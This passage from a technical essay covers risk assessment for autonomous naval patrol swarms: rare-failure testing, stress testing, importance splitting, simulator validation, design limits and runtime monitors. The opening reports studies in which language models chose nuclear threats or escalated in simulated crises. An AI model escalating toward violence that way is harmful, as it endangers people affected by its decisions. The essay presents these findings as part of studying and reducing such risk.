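Models choose nuclear use much less often when they answer single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8–22%. All five answers were the same for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not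 others, so a planner built on that model would have no fixed reaction ratio.

Repeated decisions could explain part of the gap between these results and Payne's. The model that chose nuclear weapons most often did so in 1.9% of its answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The opponents' reactions, the scenarios and the scoring could account for the rest of the gap.

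Earlier experiments found similar tendencies. According to Stanford HAI, a 2021 study found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each play all eight nations in a 14-day crisis, with ten runs for each setup. All five models escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

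These models may not represent real leaders well. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO wargame, found that off-the-shelf models tend to make states behave too rationally and can understate the role of leaders' psychology and political volatility. This matters less if a navy installs the same model in its swarm, because the assessor then needs to know how the model itself behaves. But these experiments gave models the role of national leaders, so they provide no escalation rate for a planner that positions patrol boats.

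### How automation can limit escalation

Automation can also slow or stop an escalation. An automatic pause ended the fall in futures prices, and no person could have ordered it within half a second. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that escalation in simulations often stays limited, and that the most common outcomes are stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage. These results offer some reassurance about all-out war, but little to an assessor who must prevent the severe damage.

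*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes two simple changes that reduced escalation in a version of Rivera and colleagues' game. A small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight nations, with ten runs for each setting. Making the model's answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions.

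Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so their evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Even with the de-escalation prompt, the average escalation score on the last day was 6.5, more than twice the average for the whole game, so the prompt slowed escalation but did not stop it. Less random answers are also easier for an opponent to predict and exploit.

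Limiting the patrol's reactions directly is more dependable. If it answers every action at half strength, *ab* stays below 1 against any opponent whose reaction ratio is under 2. In the example with jammers, the patrol would have to cut its response from 20 jammers for every ten approaching boats to fewer than five. An opponent can take advantage of such restraint. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, although the rules rewarded escalation. An unarmed patrol can probably accept this risk more easily than a warship, since it has no crew to protect and can give up its patrol area for a time.

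## Simulating and testing for rare swarm failures

Any calculation of the patrol's risk depends on quantities that somebody has to measure, such as the branching ratio, the message delay and each vessel's correction rate. Trials at sea can supply many of these. They are much worse at showing how often the patrol will lose 20 or more vessels, because a loss that happens once in 1,000 missions will probably not occur in a few dozen trials. The assessor therefore combines trials with simulation, in this order:

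1. Simulate every vessel individually, with its own position, clock, battery and map, for the full 72 hours.
2. Vary the weather, jamming, traffic and faults from run to run.
3. Search for combinations of events that lead to swarm failure.
4. Estimate the probability of swarm failure.
5. Check the simulator's predictions against trials with more and more vessels and hours.

If a trial contradicts a prediction, the assessor corrects the simulator and starts again.

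### Why plain testing takes too long

If each mission has the same independent chance *p* of swarm failure, the chance of *n* missions without one is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, a navy needs enough clean missions to bring this chance down to 5% at *p* = 0.001:

*n* = ln 0.05/ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

At 72 hours each, that is nearly 25 years of running time for the whole fleet. If one swarm failure occurs during those missions, the requirement rises to about 4,740 missions, or 39 years.

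The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It is not the probability that the swarm is safe enough. Even a swarm twice as safe as the budget requires, failing in one mission in 2,000, has only a 22% chance of passing the test.

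Running ten patrols at once would cut the time to two and a half years but require 1,000 vessels. If all ten patrols sailed in the same sea, they would share storms and satellite outages, so they would not count as ten independent tests.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Aircraft software often has to meet much stricter failure limits than the patrol. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail in only one of every billion ten-hour missions. That limit corresponds to an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even if testers ran 10,000 units at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

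Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected the shortcut of extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the limit, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

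The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and the engineers would believe the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts.

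The patrol's limit for swarm failure, one mission in 1,000, is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 hours. Butler and Finelli call this range "moderate reliability", and their impossibility argument applies only to rates below one failure in 10 million hours. Testing the patrol would be slow and expensive, but not hopeless. A navy might set a far stricter limit for deaths aboard a ferry, though, and the argument could apply to that limit. Butler and Finelli also point out that a failure rate that changes during the mission needs more testing, because testers have to measure it at each stage.

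### Using evidence from outside the tests

Some later researchers are more hopeful about measuring software reliability, within limits, but do not contradict Butler and Finelli. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore of Dstl (2014) argued that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically are relatively modest.

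A better way around their argument is to combine test results with what the assessor already knows from design reviews, proofs and similar vessels. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a less demanding method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only one limited statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³", and the calculation uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

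Suppose the patrol's assessor has confidence *θ* that swarm failure occurs in at most one mission in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly that or just over one in 1,000. After *n* missions without swarm failure, the confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 is

*θ*(0.9999)*ⁿ*/[*θ*(0.9999)*ⁿ* + (1 − *θ*)(0.999)*ⁿ*]

| Confidence before testing | Clean missions needed to reach 95% | Running time |
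|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 27 years |
| 80% | 1,730 | 14 years |
| 90% | 830 | 7 years |
| 94% | 215 | 1.8 years |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that fairly high prior confidence could make it feasible to test autonomous vehicles. But an assessor who starts out 94% confident gets nearly all of their final confidence from that prior, so the prior needs to be as well supported as the test results.

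A safety case divides a main claim, such as "swarm failure occurs in fewer than one mission in 1,000", into smaller claims about clocks, collisions and software updates, and links each to its evidence. One approach, Assurance 2.0, also requires explicit treatment of "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the claim about clocks could be that no test lasted longer than eight hours. A safety case does not produce a failure rate, but it makes claims without evidence easier to notice.

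Staged deployment can add evidence gradually. The navy might begin with ten vessels far from shipping, where a failure would do little harm, and use each safe period to justify a slightly more ambitious stage. This works only if the records are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether to override a car's planned manoeuvre. This software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The paper found that records which don't separate these two kinds of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

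### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Simulating a patrol is much faster than sailing one. If a computer can simulate a patrol in 72 minutes, 100 computers can simulate 3,000 in a day and a half. But most will be uneventful, so testers need a way to find the ones that go wrong.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for likely failures in simulation. At each step, the algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as a gust or a lost message. The logarithm of each disturbance's probability is added to the run's score, so unlikely disturbances lower the score more. A run that ends in failure receives a bonus, while any other run loses points according to how far it was from failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the highest score goes to the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

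In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a collision and tells them to climb or descend. The algorithm controlled how the simulated pilots flew when not following a warning. It found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Random simulation found none in a comparison with equal computing time.

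The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. Some came from the way the system coordinated aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and then an instruction to keep the same climb rate, so all three closed on one another without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem, but no test with two aircraft could have revealed it. A search for failures on the patrol should therefore include groups of at least three vessels.

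The 18% is the share of starting situations from which a search for near-collisions, with 2,000 attempts each, found at least one, not a failure rate. Random simulation of almost 6 million encounters, using a later version of ACAS X, gave a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of that share.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) states that finding the most likely failure is useful because it shows how the system can fail and sets an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. But this limit applies to each failure path separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion and a million others are about as likely, the total is about one in 1,000. The search may also miss the most likely path, and failures may exist even when it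 finds none.

The method can also compare two versions of the software. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the algorithm for making only one of them fail. They searched 27,000 paths for failures of each system alone and found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X allowed and 39 that only TCAS allowed. Before installing an update on 100 vessels, the patrol's engineers could search in the same way for accidents that the old software would have avoided.

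### Estimating a rare probability by splitting

Estimating a failure's probability takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. With *n* random runs, the relative error of the estimate is about √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), where *p* is the true probability. If *p* is one in 10,000, a relative error of 10% requires about a million runs.

Importance splitting reduces the work by restarting simulations that have come close to failure. For the patrol, testers could set levels at 5, 10, 15 and 20 lost vessels. They start *M* patrols and save the complete state of each one when it reaches five losses. From these saved states, they start *M* new runs with fresh random events and save those that reach ten losses. They do the same for 15 and 20. To estimate the probability of losing 20 vessels, they multiply the shares of runs that reached the next level at each of the four stages.

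If the chance of reaching each next level is 0.1, the probability of swarm failure is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. In the ideal case, the relative error is about

√(Σₖ (1 − *pₖ*)/(*Mpₖ*)) = √(36/*M*)

where *pₖ* is the chance of passing stage *k*. An error of 10% requires *M* = 3,600, so the four stages need 14,400 partial runs instead of a million complete ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies the method to communication networks, notes that the estimate is unbiased under ideal independent sampling. In practice, runs from the same saved state share a history, so the error is usually larger than the formula gives.

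*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out that the choice of levels matters a great deal. Testers can fix the levels beforehand or let the program set them during the simulation, for example by always keeping the same fraction of the most advanced runs. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) calls the second approach adaptive splitting. Counting lost vessels would not help with the patrol's clock fault, because the count does not show how close the clocks have drifted to the five-second limit. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) handles failures of this type by including timer values in the measure of closeness to failure.

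Splitting can also miss a sudden shared failure. Suppose a faulty update sinks all 100 vessels in one patrol in 10,000. There is a 70% chance that none of the first 3,600 runs includes this failure, in which case the estimate leaves it out. If one run includes it, the estimate gives it nearly three times its true weight. Testers should simulate patrols with the faulty update separately and multiply the result by the update's probability. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) similarly warns that too few samples at each stage can make the estimate substantially wrong, and notes that many real systems have several ways to fail.

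*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) uses splitting to estimate the risk of collisions among several autonomous vehicles. The method suits swarms because the simulation can follow every vehicle, but the simulator must be able to save and restore every vehicle's complete state.

### What a proof can cover

Reachable-set analysis can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible under stated assumptions. It calculates a set that contains every state a vessel could reach from its possible starting points, whatever disturbances occur within given limits. If the set includes no collision, the vessel cannot collide while those limits hold. The 5-metre bound on a vessel's position error is a simple example that assumes limits on the current and a fixed correction rate.

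The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of vessels. Suppose four quantities describe each vessel and a computer divides each quantity into ten ranges. One vessel then has 10,000 possible states, two vessels have 100 million, and a hundred vessels have 10⁴⁰⁰. Some methods avoid listing states by enclosing them in simple shapes such as boxes. But the boxes also contain states that cannot occur, and over a long mission they may grow until those impossible states include a collision.

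Engineers can instead prove a property of one vessel and its neighbours, for example that a vessel stays at least 200 metres from the one ahead if its position reports are less than five seconds old. The same proof then covers every vessel in the line, but only while the reports are that recent. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) raises the related question of whether a property proved for *n* robots still holds with one more or one fewer. An assessor cannot assume that it does, because one more vessel could overload a radio channel.

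Statistical model checking gives up proof in return for scale. The tester states a requirement precisely, such as "fewer than 20 vessels sink within 72 hours", and a program runs as many random simulations as the chosen confidence requires. By a standard formula, estimating any probability to within *ε*, with a chance *δ* of a larger error, takes at most

*n* = ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²)

runs. For one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 runs. The number is the same for ten vessels and for 100, although each run takes longer with 100. An error of one percentage point is useless for a budget of one in 1,000, however, and reducing it to 0.01 points would take 184 million runs. Sharper formulas reduce the number for small probabilities, but rare failures still call for splitting.

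*AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking to robot control software. The method took longer to run when testers asked for more confidence, but it scaled better than a program that checks every possible state as the simulated robot's world grew. Fixing the accuracy beforehand prevents testers from stopping when they like the result. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) warns that too few simulations or arbitrary stopping rules can produce weak results that others cannot reproduce.

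### When averages hide a chain failure

Another way to simplify a model of a large swarm is to count the vessels in each condition and ignore which vessel is which. If each of 100 vessels can be in any of six conditions, there are about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ combinations, but only about 97 million possible sets of counts. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues built a model of this type in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) for robots that move racks around a cloakroom. Its six conditions include searching for a rack and avoiding an obstacle, and its equations describe the average number of robots in each.

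The mean-field approximation goes further and ignores random variation around the averages. An analyst lists the ways a vessel can change condition and the rate of each, then multiplies each rate by the share of vessels it applies to. This gives the average flow from one condition to another, which the analyst treats as the actual flow. The approximation is reasonable for very large swarms. If each vessel independently has a 10% chance of being out of action, the share out of action typically varies by 3 percentage points among 100 vessels but by only 0.3 among 10,000.

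For a chain failure, let *h* be the share of vessels that have failed and still endanger others. While most of the swarm is intact, it changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = *λ* + *ah* − *ch*

Here *λ* is the rate of first failures, *a* is the rate at which each failed vessel causes further failures, and *c* is the rate at which failed vessels stop being dangerous. The branching ratio *R* is *a*/*c*. For *R* = 0.9 and the patrol's failure rate, the approximation predicts that every patrol loses 7.2 vessels, which is too few for swarm failure. The branching formula gives the same average but predicts that one patrol in 12 loses 20 or more. About half of patrols lose none, and a few long chains of failures raise the average to 7.2.

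When *R* is above 1, the approximation errs in the opposite direction by predicting that every chain grows, although at an *R* of 1.5 about 42% die out by chance. It also assumes that a failed vessel is equally dangerous to all the others, but a wreck in a line mainly threatens the next few. The approximation is good for comparing designs quickly, but an assessor who needs the probability of swarm failure should simulate individual vessels.

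### Comparing the simulator with real vehicles

Running a simulation many times can make its result more precise, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulator. *Engineering Swarms of Cyber-Physical Systems with the CPSwarm Workbench* (2021) describes simulations of drones searching an area at two levels of detail. In both, more drones finished the search sooner. The detailed simulation was repeated until its relative error was below 10% with 99% confidence, but its search times were still not comparable with those of the simpler one.

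Abeywickrama and colleagues then tested real robots. Five robots searched a room 3.7 metres square for racks, and had to stay out of a zone in front of a fire exit. Only one robot at a time was allowed in the buffer zone around it. The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five physical trials, each lasting 200 seconds. The detailed simulator and the real robots used the same control code.

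| Average time per trial with | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| a robot in the forbidden zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| more than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| a single robot in the buffer zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simulations correctly predicted that the robots would break the rule, but underestimated for how long. The gap was largest, a factor of four, for the measure that involves several robots in the same place. That is a bad sign for predicting collisions, although chance could explain part of it. There were only five physical trials, the robots moved at random, and the cameras sometimes lost sight of them. Abeywickrama and colleagues also attribute the gap to small inaccuracies in the simulation that accumulate over a trial. A patrol lasts about 1,300 times as long as one of these trials, so they would have much more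 time to grow.

For the patrol, the assessor should write down the simulator's predictions before each trial, including the spread of the gaps, the share of lost messages and the clock differences. Size and length should first be increased separately, so that the cause of any disagreement is easier to find. A trial of eight vessels for 72 hours can reveal drifting clocks and weakening batteries, while a trial of 100 vessels for eight hours can reveal an overloaded radio channel. Sending 100 vessels out for 72 hours makes sense only after both trials, because weak batteries and a crowded channel may be harmless separately but dangerous together. Small tests can also miss problems, since the single aircraft that the Docklands crew could have sent up would have measured the wind but not revealed the collisions.

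### Signs of a misleading simulator

A simulation may understate rare swarm failures if it gives every vessel its own independent random noise. Suppose each of 100 vessels has a 10% chance of being disabled by weather during a patrol. If the simulator draws a separate random number for each vessel, 20 or more are disabled in about one patrol in 500. If a single storm disables either all of them or none, 20 or more are disabled in one patrol in ten. Both cases average 10 disabled vessels per patrol, so matching the average isn't enough, and the assessor has to check whether the real vessels' errors rise and fall together.

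Another sign is that all the vessels read the same perfect clock. This is easy to overlook because a simulator needs its own clock to keep events in order, and a programmer may let every vessel use it. The patrol's fault at hour 60 then cannot occur in any run, and more runs would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Each simulated vessel needs its own clock with realistic drift, and its messages need realistic delays.

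Short runs are a third sign, particularly if each begins with full batteries, empty message logs and freshly set clocks. Nine such eight-hour runs test only the first eight hours of a patrol. To save time, testers can start some runs at hour 54, but they should take the starting conditions from a complete run or a real vessel's log instead of guessing them. They should also plot the failure rate by mission hour, since a rate that is still rising when the runs end will probably be higher later.

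Testers can check for all three problems by planting faults with known effects. For example, they can give two neighbouring vessels clocks that drift apart by two seconds a day and see whether one starts discarding the other's reports at hour 60. If neither does, the simulator's estimate of swarm failure should not count towards the patrol's budget.

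## Setting design limits that stop failures from spreading

A simulator that passes these checks can still miss the combination of faults that ends a real patrol. Design limits restrict how much a failure can grow or spread, even one that nobody predicted. Engineers can limit how long an error grows, how large an area of sea and how many vehicles it can reach, and how strongly one vehicle affects another. Each limit also makes the mission less capable, usually by reducing coverage.

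### Limiting time

Two clocks in the patrol drift apart by two seconds a day, so the difference between them reaches the software's five-second limit at hour 60. If the vessels reset their clocks to a common time every 12 hours, the difference stays at about a second or less, however long the mission lasts. Under jamming, they have to get that time from one another by radio. This uses bandwidth on a busy channel, and one vessel with a badly wrong clock could pass its error to the rest.

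Restarting a vessel's computers clears full counters, clogged memory and accumulated timing errors, as it would have done for the Patriot battery. The vessels should take turns, because restarting them together would leave the whole line unwatched. With one restart every 14.4 minutes, each of the 100 vessels restarts once a day. Taking turns also means the vessels don't all reach the same running time at once. If a fault appears 20 hours after start-up, it strikes one vessel every 14.4 minutes instead of all 100 together, and the crew has about four and a half hours between the first failure and the twentieth. The crew must also stagger the first start in harbour, or some vessels will still reach 20 hours together.

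Restarts take each vessel off watch for a few minutes a day, and they can also cause accidents. The patrol's software treats a vessel as lost after 60 seconds of silence, so a two-minute restart would make the next vessel move in to close the gap. A vessel therefore needs to announce its restart, and its neighbours need to leave its place free until the announced time has passed. Engineers will find little guidance on restart schedules, since maintainability was one of the least discussed qualities in the drone research that Zhang and colleagues surveyed.

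An order can also carry an expiry time, after which the vessel stops acting on it unless the crew renews it. The patrol's rule of stopping after an hour without contact works this way. Engineers could also make messages between vessels expire, so that a false report of a sinking disappears from the shared map after ten minutes unless another vessel confirms it.

Shorter expiry times limit the damage but make the patrol easier to disrupt. Cutting the expiry time from an hour to 30 minutes halves the distance a runaway vessel can cover, but more jamming interruptions will outlast it and stop the patrol. If interruptions last 20 minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, about 5% outlast an hour and 22% outlast 30 minutes.

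### Limiting area, numbers and weapons

A boundary keeps a vessel off a shoal only if the vessel's position estimate is right. Without satellite positioning, a current of half a knot can add 0.9 kilometres of error every hour. After a little over three hours, a vessel could reach a shoal 3 kilometres outside its boundary while its estimated position was still inside. The permitted area should therefore shrink by 0.9 kilometres an hour on every side until the vessel gets a reliable fix. This means the patrol covers less of the sea the longer the jamming lasts.

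Sending fewer vehicles limits how many one bad order can misdirect, but also reduces coverage. Shriwastav and Song (2020), in *Coordinated Coverage and Fault Tolerance using Fixed-wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, calculated this trade-off for aircraft circling over an area in a honeycomb pattern. If each circle is no wider than the patch of ground that one aircraft's sensor covers, the fleet can see every point all the time. Circles up to 1.37 times as wide still let the fleet see every point once per loop. At the maximum width, each aircraft covers 1.87 times the area, so the fleet can be about 46% smaller, ignoring the edges of the area, but each point may go unwatched for part of every loop.

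A navy can also limit how many vessels receive a software update at first. If the swarm fails when 20 vessels sink, installing the update on only 19 for the first few patrols prevents a defect in it from directly sinking enough vessels to cause that failure. The drawbacks are that old and new software must work together and that most of the fleet receives useful repairs late.

The number of weapons aboard an armed swarm caps the number of wrong targets it can hit. A hundred drones with two missiles each could hit 200, but only ten if ten of the drones carried one missile each and the rest were unarmed. A software limit of ten shots for the whole swarm is less dependable because the drones have to share a count. If jamming split the swarm, each half might fire ten. Giving each drone a fixed allowance before launch removes the need for a shared count, but the drones with shots left may then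 be far from the targets that matter.

### Weakening the links between vessels

Doubling the spacing to a kilometre gives a follower twice as long to react if the vessel ahead stops suddenly, but it leaves gaps in surveillance unless the sensors can cover the wider spacing. The wider spacing also doesn't improve string stability, which depends on how the vessels respond.

Gentler responses keep a swarm stable when updates are less frequent, but they reduce accuracy. If the patrol vessels corrected their position errors half as strongly, they would stay stable with fixes up to 40 seconds apart instead of 20, but a steady current of half a metre a second would hold them 10 metres out of place instead of 5.

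Engineers can also limit how much of a lost vessel's work its neighbours accept. In the load example, losing one vessel overloaded the vessels on both sides because each took half of its work. If each neighbour accepts only the extra 25% that it can carry, neither fails and the failure doesn't spread. But half of the lost vessel's sector stays unwatched, and if that lasts more than an hour, it is one of the losses the assessor set out to prevent.

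Dividing the swarm into separate groups sets a firmer limit. Suppose the patrol sails as five groups of 20. The groups exchange no messages, use different radio channels, do not take over one another's work, and stay far enough apart that a wreck in one group does not endanger another. A chain of failures can then reach at most 20 vessels, even if each failure causes more than one other on average.

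But 20 losses already count as swarm failure. At a branching ratio of 0.9, an undivided patrol loses 20 or more vessels about once in 12 missions. In the branching model, dividing the patrol into five groups of 20 doesn't change that figure, because a chain of failures that would have reached 20 vessels can still do so within one group. Ten groups of ten lower it to about one in 110, since failures must then start in at least two groups. That still exceeds the budget of one in 1,000, so the patrol would also need a lower branching ratio.

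The groups also can no longer help one another. If the patrol has five spare vessels that can go anywhere, the chance of needing more than five is about one in 10,000, counting only independent failures. If each group has its own spare, the chance that some group needs a second one is about one in 22. Similarly, when many of Shriwastav and Song's aircraft fail at once, the survivors can form clusters that have no contact with one another. Shriwastav and Song add an aircraft with a longer-range radio, which flies higher, counts the survivors and assigns them new circles. On the patrol, such a coordinator would restore coverage but would also reconnect the groups, so its own errors could reach all of them.

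Dividing the swarm into groups does not protect it from a shared software defect. A faulty update stops all five groups in the same minute, and with a beta factor of 10%, the chance of swarm failure from shared causes stays at about 7 in 10,000 per patrol.

### Do different software versions fail separately?

Running a different version of the software in each group might confine a defect to one group. Each vessel could also run several versions that vote on every decision. Both ideas depend on the versions having different faults, but Knight and Leveson found that programmers working separately made many of the same mistakes.

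Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with AI coding agents in place of programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed a screening test each ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous.

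Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. About 68% of the possible trios had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one input, so shared errors removed most of the expected benefit of voting.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for 12 language models on 224 short programming contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct result from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than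 the programming language or the wording of the request. The contest problems had clear specifications, so the ambiguous requirements of a real swarm could produce more shared errors.

Suppose the patrol's vessels are split into six groups of 16 or 17, each group runs a different version of the software, and all the swarm's shared failures come from software. If 30% of those failures come from errors that several versions share, the chance of swarm failure falls from about 7 in 10,000 patrols to about 2. The 30% is an assumption, and the real share could be much higher if the requirements are ambiguous. Smaller losses become more frequent because each version has its own defects, and about 30 patrols in 10,000 would lose a whole group. The navy also has to maintain six programs and, if the groups communicate, test whether all 15 pairs of versions interpret messages the same way.

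### A simple controller that can take over

A backup that works very differently from the main software is less likely to share its faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues this for systems with learned components, where copies and alternative versions can still share design faults. Runtime assurance applies the idea by having a simple, verified monitor take over from a complex controller when the system nears a safety limit.

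The best-known design, Simplex, has a complex controller that carries out the mission, a simple backup that can only keep the vehicle safe, a monitor that tracks the vehicle's state, and a rule that decides which controller is in control. On a patrol vessel, the complex controller might be learned steering software, and the backup might hold the heading and put the engine into reverse.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common switching rule. The monitor calculates where the vehicle would be one step later if it followed the complex controller's command. If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still keep the vehicle safe. This rule does not require predicting what the complex controller will do next, so engineers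 can replace that controller without verifying the monitor again.

The same method can protect a vehicle when its human pilot fails. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. Its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The backup was a single fixed manoeuvre that pilots already knew.

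Engineers normally verify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this step, and applied the design to groups of F-16s and to multi-robot coordination. It proved that neural networks would not cause collisions among the F-16s, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that the switching rule is specific to each system. A rule that works for aircraft therefore can't be assumed to work for boats.

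A monitor that intervenes too often causes problems of its own. While the F-16 system was being developed, one pilot said that pilots would probably switch it off after a single false recovery. If each patrol vessel's monitor raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the patrol would have about seven needless stops in 72 hours, and each would force the vessels behind to react.

### A stopping-distance example

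A switch between controllers acts abruptly. A barrier function lets the monitor intervene gradually, by changing a command only as much as safety requires. In one dimension, engineers define a quantity *h* that is zero or more while the vehicle is safe, and require

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant. The nearer *h* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. It never falls faster than *h*₀e^(−*γt*), where *h*₀ is its starting value, so it cannot become negative.

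Suppose a patrol vessel approaches one that has stopped, and must stay at least 200 metres away. If *s* is the distance left before that limit, *v* is the speed and *b* is the braking that the engine can always deliver, then the vessel can still stop in time as long as

*h* = *s* − *v*²/(2*b*) ≥ 0

When the controller orders an acceleration *u*, *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/*b*. Putting this into the barrier condition gives the highest acceleration that the monitor allows:

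*u* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

The vessel needs 125 metres to stop from 5 metres a second (about 10 knots) when braking at 0.1 m/s². The table uses *γ* = 0.05 per second.

| Distance to the stopped vessel | *h* | What the monitor allows at 5 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 175 metres | acceleration up to 0.075 m/s² |
| 425 metres | 100 metres | steady speed |
| 375 metres | 50 metres | braking at half strength or more |
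| 325 metres | 0 | full braking |

A plain Simplex switch would do nothing until 325 metres and then brake fully. The barrier function slows the vessel earlier, which is smoother for the vessels behind but wastes time whenever the obstacle moves away by itself.

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the rule. If weed on the propeller reduced the true braking to 0.08 m/s², a vessel that began full braking at 325 metres would need 156 metres to stop, ending up 169 metres away. A position report ten seconds old would reduce that distance by another 50 metres. The monitor also needs its own measurement of distance, such as radar, because a wrong satellite position would otherwise cause errors in both the monitor and the steering software.

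### Safe vessels that block one another

Two vessels that obey such a rule can meet at opposite ends of a narrow channel, stop at the required distance and wait for each other indefinitely. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, showed that robots with barrier functions can stop in this way before reaching their goals. These deadlocks occur at the edge of the safe region, where one more movement would break a limit. Grover and colleagues devised a method of resolving them without a central controller, simulated it with two and three robots and tested it on real ones. They also found that the analysis becomes roughly exponentially harder as robots are added, which is discouraging for a swarm of 100.

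One remedy is to agree beforehand who gives way. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) designed a controller for robots whose paths cross in a warehouse. It sets a preference for which robot in each pair should yield, without fixing the crossing order for the whole group. They proved that deadlock cannot occur if these preferences and the robots' normal speed controllers meet certain conditions, but they tested the controller only in simulation. Because real robots have limited braking, the controller needs a larger safety margin than the basic rule provides. It also needs one computer that receives every robot's position and speed, so it would make the patrol depend on a single machine and its radio link.

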